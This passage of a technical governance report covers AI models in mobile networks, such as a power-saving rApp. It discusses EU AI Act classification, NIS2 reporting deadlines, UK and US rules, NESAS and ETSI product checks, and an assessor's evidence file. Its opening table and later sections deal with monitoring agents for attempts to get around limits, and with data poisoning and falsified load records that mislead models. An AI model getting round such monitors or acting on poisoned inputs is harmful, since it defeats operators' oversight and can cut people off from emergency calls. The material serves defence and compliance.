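| Three refused tool calls in one task | Wrong permissions or an attempt to get around a limit | Stop the task and ask a person to look |
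| A customer sends 10 times its usual number of intents | Stolen key, software fault or large event | Hold new changes and contact the customer |
| Fewer than 95 percent of completed tasks reach the measured target | Drift, bad data or a new model version | Return to engineers' manual settings |
| Two agents reverse each other's change twice in an hour | Conflicting intents or conflicting actions | Freeze the setting and trace both intents |

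Pausing the agent, like stopping the rApp, does not undo the changes it has already made. Each temporary setting, such as the cameras' priority, should therefore have an expiry time that the network enforces even when the agent is off.

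## Legal duties and independent security checks

An operator may have to show a regulator, customer or insurer how it manages its models, often soon after an outage. The two most important laws in the European Union are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in essential services. NIS2 covers public mobile networks whether or not they use AI. The AI Act's strictest rules do not apply yet, and most network models will probably fall outside them.

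### Is the power-saving rApp high-risk?

The AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), that infrastructure can include public communications networks, but only if a member state has formally identified the operator as a critical entity. The operator need not reveal this status to its suppliers. It can instead require high-risk compliance in the contract, so a supplier may not know whether the law applies to its rApp.

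It is harder to decide whether the rApp is a safety component. In the Commission's draft, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents harm to people or property. One example is AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The draft excludes AI that optimises a network or predicts its load, a description that nearly fits the power-saving rApp and the NWDAF's load forecast. It also excludes AI used only for cybersecurity, so a detector for malicious signalling storms would probably not count.

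The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, amended the Act after the Commission published this draft in May 2026. The Act now excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls this the consequence-based route, because a system can qualify even if nobody intended it to have a safety function. If the rApp switches off the only cell covering a street, someone there may be unable to call an ambulance.

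The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online list of further examples, excludes a model that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because the link to any harm is indirect, even though a wrong forecast could affect the supply. The same reasoning would exclude the NWDAF forecast, since other functions decide what to do with it. But the list includes AI that adjusts traffic lights by itself, which suggests that the rApp could be included, since it also acts by itself.

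An rApp that can switch off only capacity cells is very likely outside the category, because the coverage cells still carry emergency calls. There is a serious argument for including an rApp that can switch off a street's last cell. The European Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a limit enforced outside the rApp would help the operator's legal case and lower the severity score.

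The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. An operator should date its classification and review it when the final guidelines appear or the rApp gets a new permission.

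A model inside the category can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Its provider must then document the reasons and register the model in an EU database. An rApp that makes its own decisions is unlikely to qualify. The Commission's draft also excludes models that are part of complex interconnected systems, such as AI agents, from the exemption.

### What high-risk status would require

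The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure apply from December 2, 2027, instead of the original date of August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Separate rules for AI in regulated products, such as radio equipment, apply from August 2, 2028.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that systems in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a model is retrained every month, the operator needs to agree with its vendor on what counts as a significant design change.

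Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The Act also requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must address attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act therefore covers the attacks in the laboratory experiments on xApps and rApps, but it does not specify how large an input change a model must withstand.

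The operator, as the system's user, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to investigate slow poisoning. The vendor must also have a plan for monitoring the system after it is sold. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, only three months before the rules apply.

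An operator that changes a system so much that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's amendments, the original vendor must then supply information about known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. An operator that plans to give an rApp wider powers should check the contract for such an exclusion before signing.

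Providers have little official help with robustness testing. European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards that providers could follow to be presumed compliant with the AI Act. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The amendments also allow compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, to count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements under certain conditions. An assessor should ask whether the testing behind such a declaration of compliance included the AI model.

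### NIS2 and the reporting deadlines

NIS2 requires operators to take proportionate measures against risks to their networks. These must include risk analysis, incident handling, backups and recovery, supply-chain security, access control, and procedures for checking whether the measures work. NIS2 doesn't list AI models separately, so an operator has to show that its general processes cover them. For example, its recovery plan should include restoring an earlier model, and its supplier checks should include the companies that write its xApps.

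The directive defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so drift or a frozen counter could lead to a reportable incident without an attacker. The operator must report significant incidents, including any that severely disrupt the service or could do so.

Suppose false load records make the rApp switch off 200 cells on a Friday evening, and at 8 p.m. the operator realises that the incident is significant. It has until 8 p.m. on Saturday to send an early warning, which must indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act. A fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact, is due by 8 p.m. on Monday. The final report, including the likely root cause, is due within a month of that notification. The operator therefore needs someone on duty at the weekend who can replay the rApp's decision and check the access logs, even if a full diagnosis takes longer.

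The table compares these deadlines with others that could apply to the same failure.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours for the notification; one month after that for the final report |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days after becoming aware | A fuller report if the first was incomplete |
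| UK Communications Act | A security compromise with a significant effect on the network or service | As soon as reasonably practicable | Set by the regulator's requests |
| US outage rules at the time of the 2024 AT&T outage | A wireless outage of at least 30 minutes above a size threshold | 120 minutes after discovery | Three days for the initial report, 30 days for the final one |

If an attacker also obtained subscribers' data, data-protection law sets a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach, according to Modulos' *AI governance for telecom operators under NIS2 and the EU AI Act*. According to the same guide, the authority enforcing the AI Act will be new to most operators. One failure may therefore require reports to several authorities, and the operator should decide in advance who sends each one.

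### The United Kingdom and the United States

In the UK, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added security duties to the Communications Act, and the Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 set out the details. The regulations do not single out AI, but they broadly define "security critical functions" as those likely to have a material impact on the operation of the network or a material part of it. An rApp that controls cells across a region seems to fit this definition, though it would probably not be classed as high-risk in the EU.

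For such functions, an operator must monitor and analyse access, and keep the data needed to do so for at least 13 months. It must also review its security risks in writing at least once a year, and run tests that imitate the techniques of a likely attacker. Feeding its rApp false load records could partly meet this testing duty, but the regulations do not specifically require that test.

The government's Telecommunications Security Code of Practice explains how operators can meet these duties. Departing from the code does not in itself break the law, but Ofcom, the UK regulator, can ask an operator to explain why it did so. An operator that chooses another method should therefore record its reasons at the time.

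The US outage rules are binding and require much faster reporting than the EU's, but whether they apply depends on how many users lose service and for how long. An attack that slows thousands of phones without cutting them off might not reach the threshold. The most relevant US documents on AI are advisory, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

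US advice can still affect an operator through the equipment it buys. The O-RAN ALLIANCE follows the institute's zero-trust principles and has compared its specifications with a maturity model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA to find gaps. The alliance is aiming for "Initial", the second of the model's four stages. One remaining gap is the data operators need for an asset inventory, so buying O-RAN equipment will not give them a complete one.

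Industry standards are likewise voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires them. A contract should name the edition and the particular requirements.

### What independent product checks examine

The main independent check on mobile network equipment is the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), run by the operators' association GSMA. Under the scheme, auditors examine how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and a laboratory tests a particular product against security assurance specifications. 3GPP has written these specifications for many parts of the network, including base stations and the NWDAF.

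The laboratory checks things like access control, security logs, unnecessary network services and known software flaws. It also sends the product malformed messages, such as one with letters where a load figure should be, to see whether the product crashes or behaves unsafely. But a record that gives a cell's load as 8 percent when the cell is 70 percent full is correctly formatted, so the software can process it without error and the model can still make a harmful decision.

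NESAS is being extended to O-RAN. Operators wanted tests that outside laboratories could use to certify products, so the O-RAN ALLIANCE set up a security assurance programme with the GSMA in 2025. One of the specifications planned for 2026 covers the management platform. It could improve the protection of the software that hosts rApps, but the alliance's plan does not mention testing the models inside them.

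ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) comes closer. It says developers and operators "shall" design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. They also have to test a system before deployment, limit its permissions to those it needs, and keep an inventory that shows how its parts depend on each other. Several other useful steps are only recommendations:

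- using independent security testers
- making sure that a known good version can be restored
- checking logs for signs of drift or poisoning
- repeating security tests after a major update

Like O-RAN's list of AI controls, the standard does not specify a test method or a pass mark. In January 2026, ETSI was still developing a companion specification meant to explain how to assess compliance, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. KIOS's *Certification and evaluation* catalogues a separate ETSI document, a general test methodology for machine learning that covers reinforcement learning among other types.

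| Check | What it examines | Does it test the model with manipulated inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| NESAS with 3GPP specifications | The vendor's processes and one product's security functions | No, only the software with malformed messages |
| NESAS extension to O-RAN | Radio unit, distributed unit and management platform | Not in the announced plan |
| ETSI's AI security standard | Security throughout an AI system's life | It requires resistance and security testing, but sets no attack test or pass mark |

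A NESAS report is still useful, because an attacker often has to break into the surrounding software before falsifying a model's data. But the report does not replace the operator's own attack tests.

### The evidence file

An assessor should ask for a file on each important model. The table lists what the file should contain and which signs suggest that the operator complies only on paper.

| Evidence | What it should show | Warning sign |
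|---|---|---|
| Legal classification | Why the model is or is not high-risk, and which limits this conclusion depends on | The file quotes the Commission's example but does not list the cells the rApp can switch off |
| Inventory and risk scores | Data sources, permissions, owner, assumed controls and dates | Every score matches the published O-RAN table |
| Attack tests | Model version, size of the input changes, pass marks and failures | The vendor reports "adversarial training" without any results |
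| Supplier records | Software components, signatures, and the version that an outside laboratory tested | The certificate covers an older product |
| Monitoring | Thresholds, alarms, and who responded to them | Nobody has ever triggered a test alarm |
| Fallback and recovery | The date, duration and result of the last exercise | There is a plan but no record of anyone trying it |
| Incidents | When staff became aware, what they knew and when they reported it | The recorded time of awareness is the end of the investigation |

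Documents can look complete but describe a different system from the one in use, so the assessor should also trace one live decision through the file. For the power-saving rApp, they could choose a cell it switched off last Friday and find the model version in the log. ETSI requires developers to publish a digital fingerprint for each model component they supply, which the assessor can use to check that the running model is the one in the test report.

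Suppose the fingerprints differ because the rApp retrained in October, after the latest attack test in June. The operator then has no test evidence for the model that made Friday's decision, even if every document is correctly signed. If the risk register still shows the June score and nobody can say who approved the October version, the operator also has gaps in its risk monitoring and change control.

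The assessor can then ask the engineer on duty to pause the rApp in a laboratory copy of the network and turn its cells back on. An engineer who has practised this will need a few minutes. If the engineer has never seen the procedure, or lacks permission to carry it out, the operator cannot rely on the fallback described in its file.
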